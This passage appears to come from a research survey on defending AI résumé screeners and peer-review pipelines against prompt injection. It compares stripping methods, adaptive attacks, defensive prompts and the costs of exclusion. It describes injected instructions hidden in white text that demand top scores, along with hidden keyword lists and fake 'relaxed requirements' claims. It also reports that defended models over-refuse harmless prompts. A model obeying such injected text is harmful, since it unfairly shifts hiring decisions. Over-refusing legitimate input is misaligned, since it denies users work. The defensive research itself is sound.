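cᵢ = P(sᵢ contradicts I)

An ordinary fact, such as a company's revenue, neither supports nor contradicts a request to summarise a report, so both values are close to zero. An order to abandon the summary should have a negative aᵢ and a high cᵢ. SONAR combines them into a suspicion score:

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

SONAR marks a sentence as suspicious if its score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's mean score. It also marks any sentence that the inference model classifies as a likely command. It then deletes the marked sentences, along with neighbouring sentences that fit the task poorly or are closely connected to a marked one, and joins the rest in their original order.

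The published procedure deletes everything between the first and last sentence in the suspicious group, because the designers prefer losing a harmless sentence to leaving a fragment of an attack. Extending the deletion beyond the marked sentences matters for security. When protecting Llama 3 8B, SONAR let through at most 1.9% of four kinds of attack, but 25.5% of one kind succeeded when Datta and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences. The extension also removes legitimate text, and it could delete almost the whole document if one suspicious line is near the top and another is near the bottom.

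SONAR always deletes something from a document of more than one sentence. If no sentence stands out, it removes the one with the highest suspicion score, in case it has missed a subtle injection. On clean inputs, this lowered task fidelity by between 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points for the five models tested. Datta and colleagues consider this loss acceptable. But task fidelity measures whether the model still carries out the user's task, not whether its answer is factually right, so a summary that omits a deleted fact can still score well. In a hiring pipeline, every honest applicant would lose at least the sentence least like what the employer asked about, which might well describe a career change or an unusual qualification.

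SONAR's inference model produces only probabilities, so it can't carry out the instructions it reads. This is an advantage over rewriting the document with a language model, which can follow them. When Datta and colleagues had a model paraphrase tampered text before passing it on, the paraphrasing model performed the injected task in 82.7% of cases. The final model then looked safe because the paraphrasing model had already carried out the instruction.

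### Replacing matched text by fixed rules

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a system to protect AI agents that read messages and take actions such as sending email or making payments. Its sanitiser uses fixed rules, with no model, to find text that imitates a message from the user or the system, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. It replaces this text with a marker or a neutral placeholder and keeps the original for a later check.

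Fixed rules are fast and give the same result every time, and an operator can inspect them, but they miss whatever nobody has written a rule for. One rule matches the template of AgentDojo, the benchmark that Lim and colleagues used for most of their tests, so good results on that template are unsurprising. The zero attack success they report there comes mainly from another part of the system, which checks where an email or payment is going and achieved zero by itself. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack by about ten percentage points in two of the four task groups.

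These figures measure completed tasks and blocked actions, not how much of the injected text the rules removed. The rules would also delete too much from some résumés. When a clause addresses the agent, the sanitiser removes everything from that clause to the end of the text that the tool returned. This is sensible if attackers add their text to the end of an email, but if a résumé had a hidden instruction in its header, the sanitiser would delete the applicant's entire work history below it.

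### Rebuilding the document from the visible page

The methods so far work from wording, or from a model's reaction to wording. An operator can instead turn each page into an image, read the image with OCR, and give the model only the result:

d′ = OCR(image of d)

Text that does not appear in the image cannot enter d′, whatever its wording and however the submitter hid it. In Keuper's tests, white and tiny letters did not reach a program that worked this way. Visible instructions stay in the document, so an operator needs a second method that examines the wording to remove them.

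However, OCR errors now affect every submitter. If the software reads 2010 as 2019, an applicant loses nine years of experience. It may also read two columns as one, or drop text descriptions of images that a blind applicant's software added to the file. At a high enough resolution, OCR can also read type that is too small or too faint for a person, which puts the hidden text back in the output.

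A more cautious version keeps the originally extracted text and uses the image only as a test. For a word w that the file places in rectangle b on the page:

keep w if OCR(image of b) contains w

An OCR error can then delete a word but can't change it into another, and the operator can reduce such deletions by accepting near matches. Murray's PhantomLint makes this kind of comparison, but to strip hidden claims as well as hidden instructions, an operator would have to leave out its final check for prompt-like wording.

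### One résumé, six methods

Suppose a payroll administrator submits a two-page résumé. The first page describes her current job, including the line "Process monthly payroll for 400 staff", and lists her skills as Excel and Sage. It also has two lines of white type at the bottom. One is an instruction for the model to give her the highest score, and the other reads "Excel, Sage, Workday, SAP". The second page describes an earlier job and a bookkeeping certificate. She can use Workday but doesn't mention it in the visible text, and she has never used SAP.

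The table shows what each method would probably do, judging from its design. None of the experiments described above used such a résumé.

| Method | Hidden instruction | Hidden skills | Visible text at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal | Probably deleted | Stay | Lines that resemble commands, or that the splitter joins to the instruction |
| Extraction | May stay, as it is mid-document | Stay, unless the copied span runs into them | Words next to the instruction |
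| PISanitizer | Mostly deleted | Stay, perhaps without the first few words | Words next to the instruction |
| SONAR | Probably deleted | Stay, unless deleted as a neighbour of the instruction | Everything between two suspicious lines |
| SPILLWAY's rules | Deleted if the wording matches a rule | Deleted, because they follow the instruction | The whole second page |
| Comparison with the page | Deleted | Deleted | Words that OCR misreads, and image descriptions |

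Several methods could wrongly flag the line about processing payroll because it is phrased as a command. People often describe a current job this way, starting each line with a verb such as "manage", "prepare" or "lead". If SONAR marked both that line and the hidden instruction, it would delete them and everything between them, including the visible list of skills. The model would then receive an application with no stated skills except those in the hidden list, if that list survived.

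SPILLWAY's rules remove the hidden skills only because they come after the instruction. If the two white lines were in the opposite order, the skills would stay. In either case, the rules would remove the second page, which contains the applicant's certificate and about half of her experience.

Comparing the document's text with the visible page removes a hidden list of skills because it is hidden, whereas a method that removed the list for its wording would also have to remove honest lists. Rules that look for white or tiny type can also remove the hidden list because they, too, depend on how the page looks, but they cover only the ways of hiding text that someone has listed.

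Two of the hidden skills, "Excel" and "Sage", also appear in the visible list, so the program must compare words by position. If it checked only whether each word was visible somewhere on the page, it would keep the hidden "Excel" and "Sage", which would probably do little harm. Deleting every hidden word wherever it occurred would do more damage, because it would also remove Excel and Sage from the visible list. Comparing by position removes all four words in white and leaves the visible list as the applicant wrote it.

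Stripping also removes the hidden claim about Workday, although it is true. No stripping method can determine that this claim is true and the one about SAP is false. The applicant loses credit for a skill she has, but a recruiter reading the page would not have known about it either, and the model now judges her on the same basis as applicants who hid nothing. If Workday matters for the job, she can add it to the visible list.

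### Marking the gap

Most of the methods delete text and join what remains. After sentence removal, for example, the sentences on either side of an injection become adjacent, with no sign to the model that anything was removed. This is harmless if only the injection was deleted, but if legitimate text was deleted too, the remainder may be misleading. Suppose an applicant managed a payroll team until 2019 and then joined an audit team. If stripping deletes the words between "managed" and "audit team", the model receives a document in which she appears to have managed an audit team.

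A placeholder of the kind Lim and colleagues use prevents that false connection. But it also shows that text was removed, and the model may count this against the applicant, particularly if the placeholder contains a word such as "injection". The operator would then be penalising applicants without having decided to, including some who did nothing wrong. At the 86.1% precision that Zhang and colleagues estimated for their faster detector, about one in seven marked résumés would not have been tampered with.

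Whether to delete text silently or leave a marker can depend on what the method removes. If it removes only text that a reader of the page can't see, silent deletion is more faithful, because the page has no gap and a marker would add something to the model's input that the recruiter's copy lacks. If the method can delete visible text, a neutral placeholder such as "[text omitted]" is safer. An operator can test the placeholder's effect by inserting it into untampered résumés and checking whether they move in the ranking.

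Whether to tell the deciding model about the tampering depends on what it is deciding. Injected text is useful evidence for a phishing detector, but much less so for a model that compares applicants' experience. SPILLWAY splits this information between two models. The agent that does the work never sees the removed text. The second model can approve some actions that the system has refused, but the system does not refer a payment or message to it if the destination appears in the removed text. In a test without the sanitiser, this second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

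People can divide the work in a similar way. A recruiter who learns of a hidden line before reading the résumé may reject the applicant at once, as Natalie Park does. If one person scores the stripped résumé and another looks at the removed text, the applicant gets an assessment of her experience whatever the second person concludes about her conduct. Small employers may not have two people to spare, but one person can at least score the stripped résumé before looking at the removed text.

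### Known tricks for software, mismatches for a person

*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes a pipeline that combines several of these ideas for a medical journal. Software cleans and anonymises each manuscript, and three language models score it. Manuscripts that pass go to three human reviewers and then to an editor. The paper reports no removal rates because it presents only a design.

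The cleaning step deletes white text on a white background, text of size zero and invisible Unicode characters, and clears metadata such as author names and comments. If the file has a text layer that doesn't match the visible page, the software leaves the text unchanged and sends the manuscript to a person, since the mismatch may be a sign of tampering.

This is a reasonable division of work. Deleting size-zero text needs little judgement, because no reader could have seen it. A mismatch could be an injection or a scanned page whose text layer contains recognition errors, and deleting that layer automatically might remove the only machine-readable version of the page. The workload would depend on how strict the comparison was. If one misread word counted as a mismatch, a journal that received many scans would have to inspect most of them by hand.

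The proposed software may not be able to do all of this as described. It extracts the text first and then deletes unwanted characters by searching for patterns and Unicode categories. That will find invisible characters, but to find white letters the software would have to check the file's formatting separately.

The pipeline has a second defence for instructions that stripping leaves behind, such as those in ordinary black type. It tells the three models to treat the manuscript only as data and to report any instructions aimed at them. A single report sends the manuscript to the editor, whatever its scores. A medical paper about prompt injection, like the one by Choi and colleagues, might trigger a report by quoting an example, and the editor would have to recognise the quotation as innocent.

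Boos keeps a log of what the software removed and where. The reviewers never see this log or the models' scores, so they judge the manuscript without knowing whether it once contained hidden text. The editor deals with any suspected tampering.

The human reviewers also receive the cleaned text rather than the author's original file. The journal would need a way to carry over figures, which plain text loses. But the reviewers and the models would read the same words, so a hidden claim that survived the cleaning would appear in ordinary type, where the three reviewers could question it.

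## When screening fails

If screening misses a tampered document, the decision is as exposed as it would be without screening. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three people with experience of technical hiring to judge 61 pairings of a job advertisement and a LinkedIn profile, and all three rejected the same 19. Language models rejected these pairings 94.7% of the time when the profile was untampered. With injected text added, the models raised 42.2% of them to a potential or strong match, averaged over all the models and attacks. The sample is small, but it suggests that a missed injection can promote people whom no recruiter would shortlist, as well as change the outcome between closely matched candidates.

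Stripping can also remove only part of the injected text. The pipeline then treats the document as clean, so nobody has a reason to look at it again, and the leftover words enter the decision. An operator can check the stripped text again, preferably by another method, since a detector that missed a fragment once will probably miss it again. If the injected text was hidden, comparing the stripped text with the visible page should expose any leftover words.

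Screening with a language model has a further weakness, because the model has to read text written to influence language models. In Zhang and colleagues' Hybrid Cascade Detector, for example, fixed rules find text that is hard to see, and a model then assesses whether it is an attempt at manipulation. Injected text can't change how a rule about font size works, but it might cause the model to classify it as harmless. An operator can limit this risk by stripping everything the rules find and using the model's output only to decide which files a person should look at.

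### Checks that never finish

Screening sometimes produces no result. Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 83,277 résumés, and only 62,029 got valid results from both. The other 21,248, about a quarter, mostly failed because the slower detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, processed each résumé in a single request and exceeded the fixed time limit. The researchers say this mainly affected unusually long résumés, such as those of more than 20 pages, especially if they had tables or several columns. It is unlikely that a quarter of applicants submitted résumés that long, so many shorter ones probably timed out too.

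A pipeline needs a rule for such files before the first one arrives. The table shows four possible rules applied to the 21,248 résumés, which came from a sample of about 5,000 a month.

| Rule for unfinished checks | What happens to the 21,248 résumés |
|---|---|
| Fail open | All go to the model, probably including about 170 tampered ones |
| Fail closed | All wait or drop out, though about 99% are probably untampered |
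| Send to a person | Someone compares about 1,250 files a month with their extracted text |
| Use the faster detector's result | About 200 go to a person and the rest go to the model |

The last row depends on a subtraction. The Hybrid Cascade Detector flagged 993 résumés in the whole collection and 793 among those both detectors could process, leaving 200 among the rest. At its estimated precision of 86.1%, about 170 of these would have been tampered with.

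Failing open keeps honest applicants in consideration, but it gives anyone who has tampered with a file a reason to want the check to fail. Failing closed removes that incentive, but people with long or elaborate résumés, such as academics who list every publication, could then lose the job because a program was slow. Sending every file to a person avoids both problems in theory, but at ten minutes per file, 1,250 files a month would take more than 200 hours, which is more than a full-time job.

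Falling back on the faster detector seems clearly better here, because it costs almost nothing and leaves only about 12 files a month for a person to review. An employer could also reduce failures by checking one page at a time or by announcing a page limit in advance. Failing closed is easier to justify for a fraud check, because holding a payment for an hour may do little harm.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

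Most success rates in research on injected text come from fixed attacks, which researchers chose without regard to the particular defence. An adaptive attacker revises the text to get past the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adapted attacks to test 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The original papers reported attack success close to zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence used markers to tell the model which text to trust, much like the fence that Barach proposes for résumés. Fixed attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks beat it more than 95% of the time.

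Later studies found the same pattern with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adapted ones. On another small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model, but adapted attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. These figures depend on the attacker's skill, so a small gap may only mean that the researchers' attacks were weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new defence, reports that an automated attack made no progress against most of the combinations of model and defence tested, and rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

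Job applicants usually can't adapt their injected instructions to the screening system. They submit a résumé once, wait weeks, and may never learn why they failed. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants can neither observe nor query the employer's system, and the instructions that Akdemir and Levy found at Indeed were often popular phrases from the internet. Fixed attacks are therefore a reasonable model of most tampering in hiring today. They are a poorer model of tampering in peer review, because an author can test instructions on the same public chatbots that reviewers use. A hiring platform that gave applicants an instant score and unlimited resubmissions would lose much of the protection that employers now get from responding slowly and giving little feedback.

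### The model's own resistance

When screening misses injected text, the decision depends on how the model treats it. OpenAI has published rules for this in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version required models by default to treat any instructions in attachments, quoted text and the output of software tools "as information rather than instructions". The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, and an instruction with more authority overrides one with less. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by thezvi, lists untrusted text last, below the platform, the developer, the user and OpenAI's default guidelines.

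Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that its Claude models act on behalf of three parties: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. An applicant whose résumé Claude reads for an employer is none of these. But the document describes what Anthropic intends, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave that way.

Akdemir and Levy tested how far such an order of authority affects results. They ran 1,200 experiments on five OpenAI models, combining ten injected texts with 24 ways of building the prompt. In each experiment, a model labelled 485 criteria for 50 pairs of applicant and job, with and without the injected text. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the number of criteria for which the model found no evidence. Without a warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded in 50% of tests when the résumé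 was in the developer's message, 52% when it was in a user's message and 54% when it was in a tool's output. If the models had followed the published order, attacks should have succeeded most often in the developer's message and least often in the tool's output.

Warnings helped much more. The best prompt marked the résumé as untrusted and stated, immediately before and after it, that the applicant was trying to manipulate the evaluation. With this prompt, attacks succeeded in 4% of tests. Across all the prompts, attacks succeeded in 52.1% of tests on GPT-4.1-mini but 0.8% on o4-mini, which works through intermediate reasoning before it answers.

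Akdemir and Levy overstate their result when they describe the best combinations as 100% robust against the attacks they tried, because their test could detect only large effects. With 485 criteria, about a third of them initially without evidence, and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, an attack would have had to shift the labels by roughly ten percentage points to count as a success. An attack that inflated one criterion in 20 could have counted as a failure, yet one criterion can decide between two similar applicants.

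Rules about authority also don't protect against data injection, because the injected text contains no command for the model to ignore. In Mu and colleagues' main tests of defences, with no defence in place, invented work experience raised the rating in 41% of cases, a direct instruction in 31%, and a list of keywords in 16%. The keywords came with labels and web-page code that a real applicant's hidden list would probably lack, so the 16% figure is only a rough guide to the effect of hidden keywords, the most common form of résumé tampering.

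### What resistance costs honest applicants

Prompting or training a model to look for injected text can also make it judge clean documents more harshly. Mu and colleagues tried two defences. One added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The other, FIDS, trained the model further on general texts with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learned to point them out. The table averages attack success over the four types of injected text.

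| Defence | Attacks that raised the rating | Untampered candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Sentence in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The sentence in the prompt reduced attack success by 10.1 percentage points and the acceptance of honest candidates by 12.5 points. When tampering is rare, this harms far more honest applicants than it stops attacks. If 1% of 1,000 applicants injected text and the four types were equally common, the sentence would stop one successful attack, and about 124 honest applicants would lose an acceptance they would otherwise have received. The sentence also made almost no difference to the most effective type of injected text, a claim that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. That type succeeded in 80.9% of cases without the sentence and 80.7% with it.

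Mu and colleagues call the lost acceptances false rejections, but nobody established that all these candidates were qualified. On the same 463 untampered pairings, one model accepted 80.3% of candidates and another 19.9%. The defence may only have made the model stricter. An employer could then lower the pass mark to compensate, though the model would not necessarily accept the same candidates as before. The acceptance rate without a defence is also identical to that of one small model elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3 8B, so the trade-off may differ for other models.

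The wording of the defence could explain some of its drawbacks. Mu and colleagues' sentence orders the model to punish cheating, so the model has to judge the applicant as well as decide how to treat the text. Indeed's warning only told the model not to follow the hidden directives. For four of their five models, Akdemir and Levy saw no downside to including it in every prompt, even when the résumé was clean, but the fifth, o4-mini, sometimes refused to answer. They chose to make attacks ineffective instead of penalising applicants, partly because a third-party tool might have added the text without the applicant's permission. They had not yet measured how their defences affected the overall quality of the labels, so the warning may have drawbacks that they did not see.

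Training a model to resist injected instructions can teach it to react to the wrong features. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary version of Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6%. The training examples often had the attack near the end, and the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came late in a prompt as an attack.

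The study also found that harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", set off separate screening tools. ProtectAI v2 rejected 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Removing the words lowered the rate to 23.8%, which is good evidence that they caused many of the rejections. A Linux administrator could easily have "sudo" on a résumé. The evidence is weaker for the paper's third finding, that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics. Its accuracy figures largely match the averages from the two-question test, so position may again explain much of the loss.

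### Limiting what one document can change

Neither screening nor resistance is reliable, so an operator can also design the pipeline to limit what an injection can achieve. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and others, takes this approach. Akdemir and Levy cite it as recommending a two-model design for applications such as résumé screening. In such a design, one model reads the untrusted document but cannot act, while another part of the system acts without reading the document.

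For a résumé, the first model could fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the start and end dates of each job and whether the applicant holds a particular licence. Ordinary code would then calculate the score. An instruction to rank the applicant first has no field to go into, so it never reaches the scoring code. The fields have to be numbers, dates or choices from a list, because a free-text summary could carry the instruction forward.

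A fixed format does not make the contents true. Indeed's labeller could return only a number from 0 to 4 for each criterion, but in many tests injected text still led it to return better numbers. An invented job would also fit the format. The model could return the words that support each entry, and a program could check that they appear on the visible page. That would block entries based on hidden claims, but an applicant could still lie in the visible text.

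Scoring each résumé in a separate request protects the other applicants. When a model ranks ten résumés in one prompt, as in Baxi and colleagues' experiment, text in one of them can change how the model reads all ten. A claim that the employer has relaxed the requirements could affect everyone. If the model scores each résumé alone and a program sorts the scores, then:

rank of an applicant = 1 + number of applicants with a higher score

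When the model scores each résumé separately, a tampered résumé changes only its own score. Every other applicant moves by at most one place, and at most one person is pushed off a fixed-length shortlist. But the model can no longer compare candidates directly, and many may receive the same score.

When a decision draws on several documents, the pipeline can read them separately and combine the results. RobustRAG, a method for answering questions from retrieved web pages, has a model respond to each page in isolation and then aggregates the responses. With a simple majority vote, the right answer wins if:

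a > b + t

The right answer wins if a > b + t, where a is the number of untampered pages that support it, b is the number that support the most popular wrong answer, and t is the number of tampered pages. If two of ten pages are tampered, and six of the other eight support the right answer while one supports a wrong one, the right answer wins because 6 is greater than 1 + 2. An employer could apply this method to reference letters, but it does not help with a single résumé. Asking three models to read the same manuscript, as Boos proposes, is not equivalent, because all three receive the same injected text.

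Some systems also check the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easy because a program can search an answer for a secret it already knows. It can't detect a manipulated score this way, because a score of 92 looks the same whether or not an injected instruction produced it. Code can still catch contradictions, such as a high score for an applicant who meets none of the criteria, and send those cases to a person.

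Defences for AI agents also commonly use checks outside the model to block forbidden actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reported that it was still unknown in June 2026 whether these defences hold up against strong attacks adapted to them. *AutoDojo* found that such defences make agents less useful.

### When two layers are better than one

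An operator with two defences may be tempted to multiply their miss rates. If screening misses 10% of injected texts and the model obeys 10%, only 1% would seem to succeed. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The two calculations agree only if the failures are independent. Suppose 90% of injected texts are familiar phrases that both defences always stop, and the other 10% are unusual enough to get past both. Each defence then fails 10% of the time, and using both together does not lower that rate.

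Zhang and colleagues' two detectors show how much depends on this assumption. From the hand checks, both detectors found an estimated 517 tampered résumés, the cascade detector alone found 166, and the analyzer alone found 41. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed would be about:

166 × 41 / 517 ≈ 13

A miss rate below 2% of tampered résumés would be excellent. But both detectors look for text that a reader can't see, so they will pass an instruction in ordinary black type. Both also used GPT-5 to judge whether hidden text was deliberate, and may have shared its mistakes. The true number could be far above 13.

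*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that layers add more protection when they work by different mechanisms, because an attacker must defeat all of them at once. On that reasoning, a visual detector and a text classifier make a better pair than two visual detectors. Their failures may still be correlated, particularly if an attacker adapts a text to evade both.

Mu and colleagues' defences combined well against fixed attacks. With the prompt sentence alone, 62% of previously successful instruction attacks still worked, and with FIDS alone, 52% did. If the defences were independent, about 32% would still work against both together, and the actual figure was 30%. The combination also rejected more honest candidates than either defence alone. The prompt sentence preserved 73% of their acceptances and FIDS preserved 78%, which would leave 57% if the losses were independent, and the combination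 preserved 58%. An operator who adds layers should expect to lose more honest applicants with each one, unless the new layer only deletes text and does not change how the applicant is judged.

### Redoing decisions after a late discovery

Some missed injections are found later, perhaps because a recruiter notices white text or a better detector becomes available. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the Hybrid Cascade Detector could process about 200,000 résumés for $20, so searching old files is cheap. But files that have already passed one check contain few tampered documents, so a large share of the new flags will be false, and a person should confirm each one before anybody reopens a decision.

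The operator then needs to know whether the injected text affected the score. Testing this means removing the text and scoring the document again with the original prompt and model version, which requires records of both. A newer model would distort the comparison because it can be much stricter, as Guo found with research papers. Even the same model can give different scores to the same document, and Akdemir and Levy could not exactly reproduce their own baseline labels. The operator should therefore score both the original and the stripped document several times and compare the averages. If the old model is no longer available, the fairest substitute is to score the whole pool again with the new one.

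If the applicant would have made the shortlist without the injection, the other applicants have lost nothing, and the employer only has to address the applicant's conduct. Otherwise, the work required depends on how the model assessed the résumés. If it scored each one separately, the other scores stand, and the employer can identify the one person who would have taken the last place. If it ranked everyone in one prompt, the employer has to run the whole ranking again, and several people may change position for reasons unrelated to the injection.

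The same procedure can correct a false positive. The operator restores the text or the document, scores it again and checks whether the applicant should have been shortlisted. In either case, while the vacancy is open, the employer can interview the displaced applicant without removing anyone else. Once somebody has started the job, the employer can do little more than tell the displaced applicant what happened and offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy.

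## Choosing a response: error costs, incentives and fairness

Excluding every flagged document harms an honest person each time a flag is wrong. Removing only the suspect text does less harm to honest people, but some injected text may survive and change a decision. Exclusion is the better choice only if flags are accurate enough, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of the accuracy needed.

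### How accurate a flag must be

The calculation is an illustration with assumed costs, not a result from a study. It uses four quantities:

q = probability that a flagged document is tampered (the screening's precision)

r = probability that injected text survives stripping and changes the decision

W = cost of wrongly excluding an untampered document

M = cost of a manipulated decision

For each flagged document, the expected costs are:

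exclusion = (1 − q) × W

stripping = q × r × M

Exclusion therefore costs less than stripping only if:

q > W / (W + rM)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful and r is 5%, the threshold is 1/1.05, or about 95%. Exclusion would do less harm only if more than 95 of every 100 flags were correct.

| Chance that injected text survives and works (r) | Mistakes equally costly | Manipulated decision costs 5 times as much | Wrongful exclusion costs 5 times as much |
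|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| 16% | 86.2% | 55.6% | 96.9% |

A value of 5% is fairly pessimistic for injected instructions, since the best sentence-removal method that Chen and colleagues tested left at most about 5% of them in place, and a model doesn't follow every instruction that remains. It is too optimistic for hidden lists of skills if the stripping method looks only for instructions, because the whole list then stays in place, and in Mu and colleagues' tests a list of keywords raised the rating in 16% of cases. Better stripping raises the accuracy needed to justify exclusion, so an employer that compares the extracted text with the visible page has less reason to exclude anyone.

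The Hybrid Cascade Detector's estimated precision of 86.1% is well below 95%. With r at 5%, excluding everything it flags would be justified only if a manipulated decision cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrongful exclusion. Zhang and colleagues' two detectors do better when they agree. Reviewers confirmed all 100 résumés they sampled from those both had flagged. If the true precision were 97%, the chance of 100 correct flags in a row would be only about 5%, so 97% is a reasonable lower bound, and it passes the test.

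An employer and an applicant would probably put different values on W. An employer with 300 similar applicants loses little by wrongly excluding one, but that applicant may lose a job. An employer that counts only its own losses will therefore favour exclusion at a much lower precision than the applicants would accept.

The calculation also leaves out the damage that stripping does to honest text when the flag is wrong. If that damage is a tenth as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold falls only from 95.2% to 94.7%, so the omission matters little unless the stripping is very crude.

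A more serious omission is that the formula treats the exclusion of a tampered document as harmless, even if the applicant did not know about the hidden text. If u is the share of tampered documents whose submitters are blameless, and excluding one of them is as bad as any other wrongful exclusion, the cost of exclusion becomes:

(1 − q) × W + q × u × W

Even with perfect precision, exclusion is then better than stripping only if uW is less than rM. If W and M are equal and r is 5%, exclusion is worse when more than one in 20 tampered documents comes from a blameless person. Nobody has measured that share, and agreement between two detectors doesn't help estimate it.

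### What each policy would do to real applicants

The résumés that both detectors processed show how many people each policy would affect. Of the 878 files that at least one detector flagged, an estimated 724 had been tampered with and 154 had not. The table's last column assumes that 5% of the injected text survives stripping and works.

| Policy | Untampered résumés excluded | Tampered résumés read with the text left in | Decisions manipulated after stripping |
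|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 793 files that the Hybrid Cascade Detector flags | about 110 | 41 | 0 |
| Exclude the 517 that both flag, and ignore other flags | about 0 | about 207 | 0 |
| Exclude the 517 that both flag, and strip the other 361 | about 0 | 0 | about 10 |
| Strip all 878 | 0 | 0 | about 36 |

Acting only when the detectors agree protects honest applicants, but it lets through about 207 tampered résumés that one detector had caught. The third policy strips the injected text from those résumés. It prevents about 26 more manipulated decisions than stripping everything, but it turns away 517 people, some of whom would have deserved an interview on their visible qualifications. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the employer wants to punish tampering, because stripping alone prevents most of its effect.

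Human review can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes staff time. If an employer strips everything the cascade detector flags, the expected cost per file is 0.861 × 0.05 × M, or about 4.3% of the cost of a manipulated decision (M). If a reviewer needed five minutes to check an excerpt and confirm its removal, review would save time overall when a manipulated decision cost more than about two hours of work. Interviewing an unsuitable candidate could easily take that long, so review seems worthwhile for jobs with lengthy interviews, but it may take more time than it saves when the next step is a brief phone call.

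### Making tampering a bad bet

A policy also affects how many people tamper in the first place. In an essay that founded the economic analysis of crime, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

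EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the person places on an income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

The same reasoning applies to hidden text. Let a be an applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist honestly, b the chance if injected text goes undetected, and d the probability of detection. Suppose first that the employer strips detected text perfectly and does nothing else. The applicant's chance after tampering is:

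(1 − d) × b + d × a

This is higher than a whenever b is higher than a and detection is not certain. Stripping injected instructions without a penalty therefore gives every applicant who considers only their odds a reason to try injecting them.

Exclusion adds a penalty, the loss of the honest chance a. Tampering then pays if (1 − d) × b is greater than a, so exclusion deters an applicant only if:

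d ≥ 1 − a/b

| Applicant | Honest chance (a) | Chance if the text goes undetected (b) | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 40% | 95% |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Strong | 60% | 80% | 25% |

The chances are invented, but the pattern would hold for most plausible values. Strong applicants have a lot to lose from exclusion and weak applicants have almost nothing to lose, although weak applicants have the most to gain from tampering. When a flag is wrong, exclusion also does the most harm to strong applicants.

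An employer that strips the text can add a separate penalty F. To make tampering unprofitable, the penalty has to satisfy:

F ≥ (1 − d) × (b − a) / d

F is expressed as a multiple of the value of a guaranteed place on the shortlist. For the weak applicant in the table, F would have to be about 0.04 at a detection rate of 90%, 0.38 at 50% and 3.4 at 10%. If the penalty were a ban on future applications, each with a 2% chance of being shortlisted, it would have to cover about two applications at 90% detection, 19 at 50% and 171 at 10%. A modest penalty is enough when screening works well, but no penalty available to an employer could make up for very poor detection.

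These figures depend on applicants' beliefs about d and b, which may be far from the truth. In People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, human resources director Nathalia Aryani doubts that hidden prompts give much advantage, because recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough suitable candidates. An applicant who has only watched a video promising interviews would estimate b much higher than she does.

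### Secrecy, detection and severity

Research on strategic classification studies how to choose a decision rule when people will change their data in response to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a rule and the other, Contestant, may then alter the input. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance if it costs less than 2. In one of the paper's examples, a school predicts pupils' success from the number of books at home, and parents who learn of the rule could buy many books and leave them unread.

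Hidden text is even easier to fake than unread books, since adding a line of white type takes a minute and leaves the visible résumé intact. A false claim in visible text carries at least some risk, because an interviewer might ask about it. Jury can defend itself in this game only through the rule it chooses, so the natural response to a feature that anyone can fake with almost no effort or risk is to give it no weight, as stripping all hidden text does.

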